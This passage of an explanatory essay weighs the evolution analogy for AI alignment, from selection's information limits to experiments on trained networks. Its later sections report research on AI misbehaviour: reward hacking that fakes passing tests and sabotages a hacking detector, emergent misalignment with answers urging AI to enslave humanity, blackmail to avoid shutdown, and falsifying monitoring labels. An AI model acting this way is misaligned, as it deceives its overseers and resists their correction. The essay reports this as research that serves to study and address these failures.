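The physicist David MacKay came to a very different conclusion in a 1999 paper and in a chapter on sex and information in his 2003 textbook. In his model, a genome is a row of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation, which agrees with Kimura. When parents mix their genes, it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation.

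Sex makes this difference by restoring variety. Suppose the genome has G = 100 million bits, the size Worden uses for humans. Random genomes then have 50 million good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000, and the fitter half averages about 4,000 more good bits than the whole population. If the survivors only copy themselves, everyone soon descends from a single fit genome, and selection can then act only on new mutations. If they mate, each child gets a new mixture of its parents' good and bad bits, so the next generation again varies widely in fitness. Kimura's limit assumes that a type can spread only by copying itself, but mating can produce a genome that no one had before.

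The number of good bits isn't quite a measure of information, though. Measured as reduced uncertainty, 4,000 extra good bits scattered over 100 million places come to slightly less than half a bit, which is within Kimura's limit. Evolution exceeds that limit later, as the gains build on each other. In an idealized large population, nearly every bit is good after about 20,000 generations, which amounts to 100 million bits of information, or 5,000 per generation on average.

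Worden rejects the assumption that fitness is a sum. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. MacKay's result also held in a version where bits interacted in pairs, but Worden considers that version still too close to a sum.

How much information natural selection adds to a genome depends greatly on how much the genes interact. Peck and Waxman (2025) explain this with a standard model in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* The model starts with a random genome of, say, five million sites and lets mutation and selection run until no single change would help. If the sites don't interact, selection changes about three quarters of them and reaches the best possible genome. If every site affects every other, evolution stops after about 17 helpful mutations,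 and nearly all of the genome is still random. In both cases a change at any site would do harm, so a biologist who counted such sites at two bits each would credit selection with ten million bits. Real genomes lie somewhere between these extremes of interaction.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit:

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

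Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequal the members' fitness is, and equals one bit if the fitter half has all the children. For 10,000 breeding adults, roughly Worden's figure for early *Homo sapiens*, the ceiling would then be 20,000 bits. Hledík and colleagues explain that Kimura and Worden arrived at much stricter limits because they left out chance. Selection that quickly spreads one variant through a population yields only about one bit per unit of C. Weak selection on a variant that would otherwise drift at random can yield up to N bits per unit of C, because it needs only small differences in fitness and still changes how common the variant is likely to become. In one of their simulations, a population of only 40 maintained 88 bits this way, with less than a tenth of a bit at each of 1,000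 sites.

An earlier simulation hinted at this. An addendum to *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* reports that a program with sexual reproduction failed to match the post's result about how much information selection can maintain. When the programmer Wei Dai rewrote the program, the amount of information maintained rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Hledík and colleagues derive the same inverse-square relationship for weak selection when populations are large and mutations are frequent.

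An online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that evolution received a handful of bits of feedback per generation in human ancestors. Kimura's and Worden's limits support this estimate, but nobody has measured the true figure, which might be hundreds or thousands of bits. The genome's capacity is less uncertain, since three billion DNA letters can hold at most six billion bits.

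Sexual reproduction also improves credit assignment. A genome succeeds or fails as a whole, but each gene variant appears in many different bodies, so over many generations its average effect separates from the effects of the genes around it. This process assigns credit to genes but not to particular acts or desires.

### A signal for every weight

Language models predict *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gave the correct token a probability of 10%, that token provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. If an untrained model gives 100,000 possible tokens equal probability, the correct one provides about 16.6 bits.

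Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. If each token supplied three bits on average, the whole run supplied 45 trillion bits, which is 7,500 times what a human genome could hold. Much of this concerned details that nobody could have predicted, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose. The model also could not have kept it all, since its weights, at 16 bits each, can hold only 6.5 trillion bits. But even that is about a thousand times the genome's capacity, so gradient descent receives far more feedback than evolution whether Worden or MacKay is right about the speed of selection.

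Selection has had more updates than gradient descent, but each was far less informative. A training program averages over a large batch of text before it changes the weights. With 15 million tokens in a batch, training on 15 trillion tokens takes one million updates. Worden estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations since brains appeared.

Evolution and gradient descent differ even more in how they assign credit. Suppose a network has a billion weights and computing its loss on a batch takes one second. A programmer could measure how each weight affects the loss by changing each one slightly in turn, computing the loss again, and restoring the weight. One update would take a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

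*Backpropagation* gets the same information in about three seconds. After computing the loss, the program calculates how the loss depends on the output of the last layer, uses that to calculate how it depends on the output of the layer before, and so on back to the first layer, obtaining the slope for every weight along the way. Because each step reuses the results of the previous one, the backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as computing the loss, however many weights there are.

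Each slope shows how a tiny change in one weight would affect the loss on one batch of data. Gradient descent therefore assigns credit very finely to weights, though not to any aims the network has.

### One score for a long answer

Reinforcement learning supplies much less information than text prediction. Developers may let a model write a long answer and then score only whether the result is right. Suppose the model answers each question k times. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) puts the useful information at:

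bits per question = k × H(R)

H(R) is the average information in one reward. For a right-or-wrong score, it is at most one bit per answer, reached when half of the answers succeed, and it falls to 0.08 bits when one in a hundred does. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens before its program passes or fails a test, it receives at most one bit of feedback, whereas a text of that length would supply about 30,000 bits at three bits per token.

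The amount networks store differs less than this. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) compares two ways of training an adapter, a small set of weights added to an existing model, on 2,000 examples: training on correct answers, and reinforcement learning to the same accuracy. It measures how much better the adapter compressed its training answers than comparable answers it had not seen, then subtracts the result for control adapters. By this measure, training on correct answers stored about 193 bits specific to the examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. The measure leaves out whatever the adapter learned about the task in general.

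Reinforcement learning gets about as many bits per signal as natural selection, which also gets one bit when it keeps half of the offspring. Like the rest of deep learning, though, reinforcement learning still uses backpropagation to compute a slope for every weight. Credit within an answer is coarse, because a simple method reinforces every token of a successful answer, including the tokens in mistaken steps.

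This matters for the objection because the densest feedback is about predicting text, while much of the feedback about how a model should behave comes as scores. A million right-or-wrong scores contain at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Developers can provide more information by scoring individual steps or writing example answers for the model to imitate. Still, the 45 trillion bits of a pretraining run are a poor guide to how precisely anyone has specified the model's goals.

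A few bits of feedback can still have a large effect. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* points out that a reward separates what matters from what doesn't, whereas text mixes the two. If a network has already learned from text what honesty is, developers may not need many scores to make it honest, or to make it pursue something that only resembles honesty in the cases they score.

### Pope's comparison of brains, cultures and genes

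Pope's calculation that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution is also about feedback. The arithmetic is right, since one ten-thousandth of a person's 1.2 billion brain updates is 120,000, compared with one update from selection.

The comparison's weak point is its assumption that one brain update is as valuable as one generation of selection. Pope suspects that brain updates are more valuable, because the brain probably uses a better learning method. But a generation of selection combines the successes and failures of a whole population, and estimates of how much it yields differ enormously. The table shows culture's lead over genetic evolution under several assumptions.

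| Bits from one generation of selection | Lead if a brain update yields 1 bit | Lead if a brain update yields 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (Worden's example) | 4,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 (Kimura's limit) | 120,000 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 (the order of MacKay's result) | 12 | 0.12 |

In the bottom right corner, culture is slower than genes. That combination is probably wrong, since people went from the first farms to computers in about 500 generations, which left little time for genetic change. The calculation also counts only one person's learning, while a culture can draw on what many people learn. Culture is therefore faster than genes, but the history of technology is better evidence for this than the count of updates.

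Pope uses the figure to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly, and a rough lead is enough for that purpose. The figure is less relevant to what people want. A billion updates give learning many chances to shape a person's wants, but the count would be the same whether the updates moved those wants toward fitness or away from it.

### When selection and gradient descent are equivalent

Some researchers doubt that the two processes are so different. Oliver Sourbut proved that a simple form of natural selection is, on average, the same as gradient descent. Imagine a genome as a list of numbers, x. It has two offspring, x + a and x + b, where a and b are tiny random mutations. One of them survives, and the fitter is more likely to. Let F be fitness and ∇F(x) the list of its slopes. For small mutations, the difference in fitness between the offspring is approximately ∇F(x) · (a − b). If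 the odds of survival shift in proportion to this difference, then:

average step = 2cσ² × ∇F(x)

Here σ² is the variance of the mutations in each direction, and c is how strongly fitness affects survival. Sideways mutations are equally likely to go either way, so they cancel out, and the remaining change points straight uphill.

The proof requires several conditions:

- Fitness is a fixed function of the genome.
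- The genome consists of a fixed number of continuous quantities.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction and vanishingly small.
- The population is a single parent with two offspring.
- Genes do not mix.

Sourbut also sketches a version for larger populations that do mix their genes. It assumes that every mutation eventually either spreads to the whole population or disappears, which rules out the formation of new species.

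Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, identify a class of evolutionary algorithms that is formally equivalent in certain settings to *stochastic* gradient descent, the usual kind, which estimates the slopes from a random sample of the data. Frank fits both natural selection and gradient descent into one equation, in which the change in a set of traits or weights is a force multiplied by a metric, plus bias and noise. In selection, the metric is the variation in the population. If nobody differs in a trait, the product for that trait is zero and selection can't change it, just as selection couldn't produce a desire for inclusive fitness that no ancestor had. Plain gradient descent needs no existing variation, and its metric treats all weights alike.

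The blogger nostalgebraist objected that "equivalence" is too strong a word for Sourbut's result. In stochastic gradient descent the noise comes from the choice of examples, so two weights that respond to the same feature of the data move together, whereas in Sourbut's model the noise comes from mutation, which moves them independently. Sourbut's step size also depends on the steepness of the slope in a way that the standard method's does not. Almost any method that tests small, undirected changes will go uphill on average, so we may learn little about selection in particular from the result. Sourbut accepted that the noise and the step sizes differ but regarded both differences as details.

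The averaging also hides a difference in efficiency. In a genome of a billion numbers, nearly all of a random mutation is perpendicular to the direction that increases fitness fastest. Even if the fitter of two offspring always survived, only about one part in 56,000 of each step's length would lie along that direction. Backpropagation computes the direction of fastest improvement for a batch exactly.

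The proof's most important condition for the evolution argument is a fixed function from genome to fitness. Real genes affect fitness through what brains learn in a changing environment, so the proof doesn't address the objection about two levels. It does bear on the objection about feedback. If selection moves in the same direction as gradient descent, only more slowly and with more noise, then sparse feedback explains why selection takes so long but not why it ends at a proxy. Sourbut expects direct evidence about trained networks to override the analogy in most cases.

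### Aims that get frequent feedback

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, draws an optimistic conclusion from sparse feedback. Like Pope, Belrose contrasts inclusive fitness, whose results are rare and often come after death, with things that bring frequent feedback in life, such as food, sex, love and revenge. Belrose argues that evolution therefore gave people values that are easy to learn, and that people learned them fairly reliably. Humans look well aligned if the standard is "pursue the things that led to reproduction in the ancestral environment". On this view, developers who choose aims with frequent feedback should also find it easy to train AI to pursue them.

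Wei Dai answered that the lesson might be to aim lower, at a target that is easy enough to hit. Proxies were good enough for evolution, at least until birth control and processed food arrived. Evolution had millions or billions of attempts, with little risk that any one of them would cause a global catastrophe. Developers of very capable AI might not have those advantages.

Dai also asked how Belrose's account could explain people who care about remote things. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to care about avoiding "astronomical waste", the loss of the vast number of good lives that a future civilization could contain, though nobody gets frequent feedback about that. Belrose replied that such goals come from thousands of years of cultural development, which biological evolution could not draw on, and that developers could give AI systems long-range goals by training them to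 imitate the human thinking that leads to such goals.

The reply accounts for the origin of Bostrom's goal but weakens the optimistic conclusion. If a mind that learned from food, pain and praise can reason its way to caring about the distant future, then frequent feedback on everyday matters doesn't limit a mind to everyday aims. The feedback would not have covered the aims it reaches by reasoning, and developers may welcome only some of them.

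Developers can still use Belrose's distinction to judge which aims are easier to train. They can check within minutes whether a program runs. But it may take years to find out whether an assistant's medical or financial advice was good, so they tend to reward advice that looks good at the time.

### What a dense signal leaves open

However much feedback there is, the loss can't distinguish between two aims that lead to the same outputs in training, as Yudkowsky argued in item 21 of *AGI Ruin*. The proof is short. Let x₁ to xₙ be the training inputs, y₁ to yₙ the correct answers and ℓ the penalty for each answer. The loss of a policy π is:

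L(π) = [ℓ(π(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(π(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

In this formula, the loss depends on the policy only through its outputs on the training inputs. Two policies that give the same output on every training input therefore have the same loss, whether n is a hundred or 15 trillion and however finely ℓ grades each answer.

More training data reduces the number of policies that fit it, but many can remain. Suppose a system must answer yes or no in situations described by 20 yes-or-no facts, which makes 1,048,576 possible situations. If training covers a million of them, 48,576 remain, and 2^48,576 different policies fit the training data perfectly. Most of these would behave absurdly in the remaining situations, and a real network would be very unlikely to learn them. But the sensible ones may include one that answers according to the user's interests and another that answers according to what the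 user will approve of.

Gradient descent will still arrive at one policy. Two networks with the same outputs can have different weights, and some sets of weights are easier to reach from a random start. Developers may also add a penalty for large weights, which favors some solutions over others. These tendencies might favor the intended aim, but MIRI expects them to favor whatever is simplest to build. In either case, the result depends on how the network learns and generalizes, and the amount of feedback doesn't determine it.

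The same limit applied to natural selection. As long as sex reliably led to children, a desire for sex and a desire for children could produce equally large families, and selection could not favor one over the other. Proxies that arise this way don't result from sparse feedback, so dense feedback doesn't eliminate them. It can make them less common by covering more of the situations in which the two aims would lead to different behavior.

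Dense feedback can also make training toward a mistaken target more effective. Suppose developers reward an assistant for cooperative replies, which raters score from 0 to 10. Some users ask for help with a plan that rests on a mistake. Replies that point out the mistake average 7.0, and replies that go along with it average 7.2 because they seem a little more cooperative. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 2. With 100 ratings of each kind of reply, the standard error of the difference is about 0.28, so chance can easily hide the raters' preference. With a million of each, it is less than 0.003, and the ratings clearly favor going along with users' mistakes.

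The extra ratings average out random errors but not the systematic one. New ratings can correct it once somebody notices it, but the developers wouldn't notice it from the assistant's scores, because those are improving.

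## What happens when networks are trained directly

If drift required two levels of optimization or sparse feedback, it should disappear when a training process has neither. Several ways of training networks differ from human evolution in one or both respects:

| Process | Levels | Signal | Where the credit goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Two (genes, then learning) | One overall result per life | Gene variants, over many generations |
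| Evolution strategies on weights | One | One score for each altered copy of the network | Random changes to all the weights at once |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | One | One score for each attempt | Every weight, but coarsely within the attempt |
| Supervised fine-tuning | One | A correct token at every step | Every weight, token by token |

In evolution strategies, a program scores randomly altered copies of a network and moves the network's weights toward the alterations that scored well. Supervised fine-tuning further trains an existing network to imitate example answers. Drift under any of the last three methods would show that drift doesn't require two-level optimization, and if it occurred under supervised fine-tuning, it wouldn't require sparse feedback either.

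The online essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further than Sourbut and recommends replacing the evolution analogy with direct evidence about trained networks. It compares AI training today to a war already under way. Knowing that most wars have had fewer than a million casualties helps when guessing about the next war, but once a war has begun, even rough estimates of its own casualties are better evidence. The direct evidence doesn't necessarily favor the analogy's critics, since some trained networks have departed from their training signal much as people departed from what evolution selected for.

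### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early demonstration using the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. A program varied the levels so that the agents could not memorize a route, but it always put the coin at the right-hand end. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

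The reward was sound. As Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent that exploits a faulty reward scores well on it, but these agents scored badly on the reward that had trained them. They had apparently never had the aim of getting the coin, and the proxy they followed stopped working when the coin was moved. Both failures came from a process with only one level of optimization.

An agent that runs to the right often bumps into the coin on its way, so the number of coins it collects can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment with 100,000 training levels, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

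A small change to the training levels largely fixed the failure. When 2% of the levels had the coin in a random place, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more variation helped further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level, and its agents went for the coin wherever it was. These changes left the feedback about as sparse as before, at one reward per level. They worked because running right and getting the coin no longer always coincided during training. Selection could not prepare ancestral humans for contraception in this way, but a developer who suspects a particular proxy can add training situations that expose it.

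How much variation is enough depends on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the location was unreliable by then.

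Another of their games resembles the human case more closely. Agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learned to value keys partly because picking up keys happens more often than opening chests. Gradient descent built this stand-in goal into the weights without the outer process that chose such goals for the learner in the reward searches of Singh and colleagues.

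The coin agents also had a *critic*, a part that estimates how much reward is coming and so helps determine which moves training reinforces. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was there, so it had learned to value the wall rather than the coin. The researchers then made the wall permeable. Agents reached it 114 times, and each time they passed through and continued to the right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to go right, not to value the wall or the coin.

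These networks were small and began with no knowledge of the world. A network that already has a concept of a coin might need less help to pick the right aim. The *CoinRun* experiment also included an agent that used a different learning method. It kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, but received no reward information there. This agent turned back for the coin where the standard agent got stuck, so better generalization was possible even though the training signal did not determine the aim.

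### Insecure code and a broad change in behavior

CoinRun gave one reward per level, so its agents' feedback was still fairly sparse. A supervised experiment with language models tests whether denser feedback would have prevented the problem. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that has a security hole, without mentioning the hole. On a selected set of open-ended questions about other topics, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, some recommending that AI enslave humanity, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

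The researchers deliberately trained the model to write bad code, so the bad code it wrote afterwards is no evidence of drift. But the training examples contained nothing about enslaving humanity, and the loss covered every token of every answer. The examples were consistent with either a habit confined to code or a general malice, and the model acquired something closer to general malice. This resembles the missing aim, because training produced a disposition other than the one its examples showed, even though no proxy failed.

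In a control experiment, the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was just as insecure, but the model trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. The effect of training on an answer depended on what kind of assistant would give that answer to that request.

The best explanation so far builds on this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for patterns of activity inside the model that grew stronger during the fine-tuning. The most important one was also active when the model read text by or about morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the model give more misaligned answers, and weakening it led to fewer. A pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and a general shift toward a bad character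 makes all 6,000 examples more probable at once. A few hundred examples of good behavior were enough to reverse the shift.

The examples fit the narrow habit equally well, so it is still odd that training doesn't produce it. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they needed an extra penalty for changing its behavior outside medicine. The general solution achieved a low loss with smaller changes to the weights than the narrow one. This agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that gradient descent settles on whatever mechanism improves the outputs most easily. In a pretrained network, though, the easiest mechanism depends on what the network has already learned, so it could also be a good one.

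Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later experiments that trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. These produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and a single rank-1 adapter was enough to induce it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The two findings may be compatible, since bad advice in ordinary language seems to produce the effect more cleanly than insecure code does.

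Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of their models at many points during fine-tuning. Broad misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping earlier. When they repeated the experiment with medical examples, the unwanted spread was to general untruthfulness, and stopping early avoided it 67% of the time. Extra feedback did harm in this experiment because training kept changing the model after it had little left to learn about the task.

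### Cheating on tests

Developers don't normally train their models on sabotaged code, so emergent misalignment might be confined to experiments. But they do train models with imperfect scores, which can allow *reward hacking*, or getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the side effects of reward hacking in a November 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

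Researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the real training of Anthropic's Claude models, chosen because they allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the program early with an exit code that made the tests appear to have passed. The model learned to cheat, and its behavior in unrelated tests became worse at about the same time. In one test, it worked on the code of a research project for detecting reward hacking and tried to sabotage the project in 12% of attempts.

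The cheating is not evidence for the evolution argument, because the score rewarded it. But sabotage also appeared, which nobody had rewarded. As with the insecure code, training on a narrow kind of bad behavior produced a broader kind, which again resembles the missing aim. Here the feedback was one score per attempt, so bad behavior can spread this way with sparse as well as dense feedback.

Anthropic's researchers then tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training on chats. Afterwards it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when working on tasks as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked much better. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Rewarding the same cheating thus had very different effects, depending on what the cheating implied about the model's character.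 The students' request for insecure code had made a similar difference in Betley's control experiment.

More precise feedback does not seem to prevent reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed language models in gridworlds, small simulated environments whose visible reward leaves out a hidden safety objective. The models pursued the visible reward, even when the researchers assigned credit more finely or used larger models, with up to 14 billion weights. Because the models were competent from the start, they quickly found a rewarding strategy and settled on it before discovering the safe one. This shows only that assigning credit more finely doesn't fix a faulty reward.

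A few examples of the right behavior may help prevent reward hacking. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that hacking requires both a faulty reward and updates that move the weights in directions unrelated to the real task. Its proposed method runs a few supervised training steps on clean data, records the main directions in which the weights move, and keeps later reinforcement learning close to those directions. This delayed reward hacking substantially.

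### Selection without a genome

Evolution strategies resemble natural selection more than other training methods do, but they act on the weights directly. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of language models with up to eight billion of them. For each update, their program makes 30 altered copies of the network by adding small random numbers to every weight, and scores each copy on the task. It then changes the original:

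w ← w + α × (average of Z × ε over the 30 copies)

Here ε is the list of random numbers added to a copy, and α is the step size. Z is the copy's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average of the 30. The update moves the weights toward the random changes in copies that scored above average and away from the changes in copies that scored below it, without computing a slope for any weight.

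Qiu and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and uses backpropagation to reinforce those that score above the group's average. Both methods use only a score for each whole answer, so the comparison shows the effect of backpropagation.

In one experiment, the reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, not on whether the answer was correct. Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this by producing a few nonsensical symbols, unless the penalty for departing from the original model was strong enough. Models trained with evolution strategies reached similar rewards without such a penalty and did not produce nonsense in any of the runs.

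Qiu and colleagues suggest a reason, though they haven't tested it directly. Evolution strategies in effect improve the average score of a neighborhood of slightly different networks. A trick that works only with very particular weights scores badly in most of these networks, so it has little influence on the update. If this is right, the method with the less informative update was the safer one here, the opposite of what the objection about feedback density would suggest.

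Later comparisons examined how the two methods affect a model's other abilities. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on an arithmetic puzzle and kept testing it on HellaSwag, a benchmark it had done well on before. Its HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO, but under evolution strategies it fell by about 10% from its best level and kept falling after the model stopped improving at the puzzle.

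*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports mixed results from training a model with four billion weights on four tasks in turn. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 percentage points under evolution strategies and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. The score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points under evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. Training on one task also changed the model's answers on the other three. Relative to the change on the trained task, this change was on average 2.34 times as large under evolution strategies as under GRPO, but the ratio varied greatly among the three runs.

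The weights themselves differed much more. After the first task the two methods had reached almost the same accuracy, but evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most weights hardly affect the score, so their updates are averages of random numbers that don't quite cancel. If every weight moved in this way, the total distance after T updates would be:

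distance ≈ α × √(d × T / N)

In the experiment, α was 0.00075, d was about 4 billion weights, T was 100 updates and N was 30 copies. The formula gives a distance of 86.6, and the measured distance was 87.3. Chance alone would produce almost all of that distance, and the useful changes were hidden among the random ones. Similarly, genetic variants that don't affect fitness become common or rare by chance.

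In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such large random changes damage a model's other abilities. Evolution strategies moved the weights of their four models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but the models generally kept those abilities. The researchers could also undo most of the smaller weight changes with little loss of performance on the trained task. They attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues reported earlier to overfitting, because that study trained on only 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so overfitting might also explain the drop in general knowledge they found.

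GRPO improved the models' first answers more than evolution strategies did, but it also made their answers less varied. Ba and colleagues therefore measured how often at least one of 32 attempts was correct. For a Llama model with three billion weights, the average over six tests was 78.6% before training, 77.0% after GRPO and 80.4% after evolution strategies.

These studies are weak evidence about values. They measured skills, and a model that forgets general knowledge hasn't acquired a new aim. The networks had also learned most of what they knew from ordinary pretraining, which gives feedback on every token. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining by evolution strategies needs large populations, so updates based on 30 copies probably work only because the networks were first pretrained with gradient descent. Still, the comparisons don't show that sparser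 or noisier feedback reliably has worse side effects.

### Teaching the reasons

The critics' strongest evidence comes from attempts to correct a failure Anthropic had found in its own models. In a fictional scenario, a model working as an agent in an organization learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes responded with blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause and compared several remedies.

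The researchers considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of chats where the model had no tools and took no actions. They believe that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

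If they are right, the signal covered too few situations but wasn't faulty. The failure resembles a broken proxy in that good behavior in training did not carry over to a new kind of situation. But the model had returned to an earlier pattern; it wasn't pursuing something that safety training had rewarded, the way a person who overeats pursues sweetness.

The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar scenarios, using examples in which the assistant doesn't take the bait. The researchers averaged the results over three kinds of scenario, in which a model could resort to blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

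| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

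The first remedy had surprisingly little effect, even though its examples closely resembled the test. The advice examples resembled it much less, since the user faced the dilemma and the assistant took no action, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text about scenarios like the test. All of these examples gave the model a correct token at every step, so feedback was equally dense throughout. The quality of the explanations made the difference. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, misaligned behavior rose from about 1% to 19%.

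A model could do well on these scenarios because it had learned to recognize them, so Anthropic also used a broader automated audit, in which another system looks for many kinds of bad behavior. Training on cases like the test did not improve the audit results, but training on advice did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on the test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

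In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Training on a large collection of these texts lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

A model can learn what a constitution requires without adopting it, just as a person can learn about inclusive fitness without making it a goal. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less, so they had absorbed at least some of it. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

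The results count against the strongest form of the evolution argument, because training on one kind of situation improved behavior in a very different one. The results don't show that the models acquired exactly the intended aim. Kutasov and colleagues tested a limited set of behaviors, mostly in small and medium-sized Claude models. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

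### How far the improvements reach

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a similar method. Researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before its final stages of training. The documents about bad behavior made the model less aligned in situations like those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests with chats and agents, the kind of document made little difference.

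The disagreement may come from the training that followed. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks designed to make the model harmless, which would support what the documents had taught. OpenAI's reasoning training had a different purpose and may have overwritten the documents' influence. The models and documents also differed, so the cause is uncertain. If later training can erase the influence of good documents, it can apparently do the same with bad ones.

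Newer evidence shows that improvements can spread beyond the cases developers train on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduced ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The agents could measure their progress on public benchmarks, which created a risk of finding methods that only raised those scores. But the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

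Failures of this general kind still occur. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Researchers can't tell from an incident alone whether a reward was faulty or good training failed to generalize, so Anthropic's interpretability team now spends more of its effort tracing the causes. Lindsey also worries that such problems will become harder to catch by reading what a model writes, because newer models can reason more without putting it into words.

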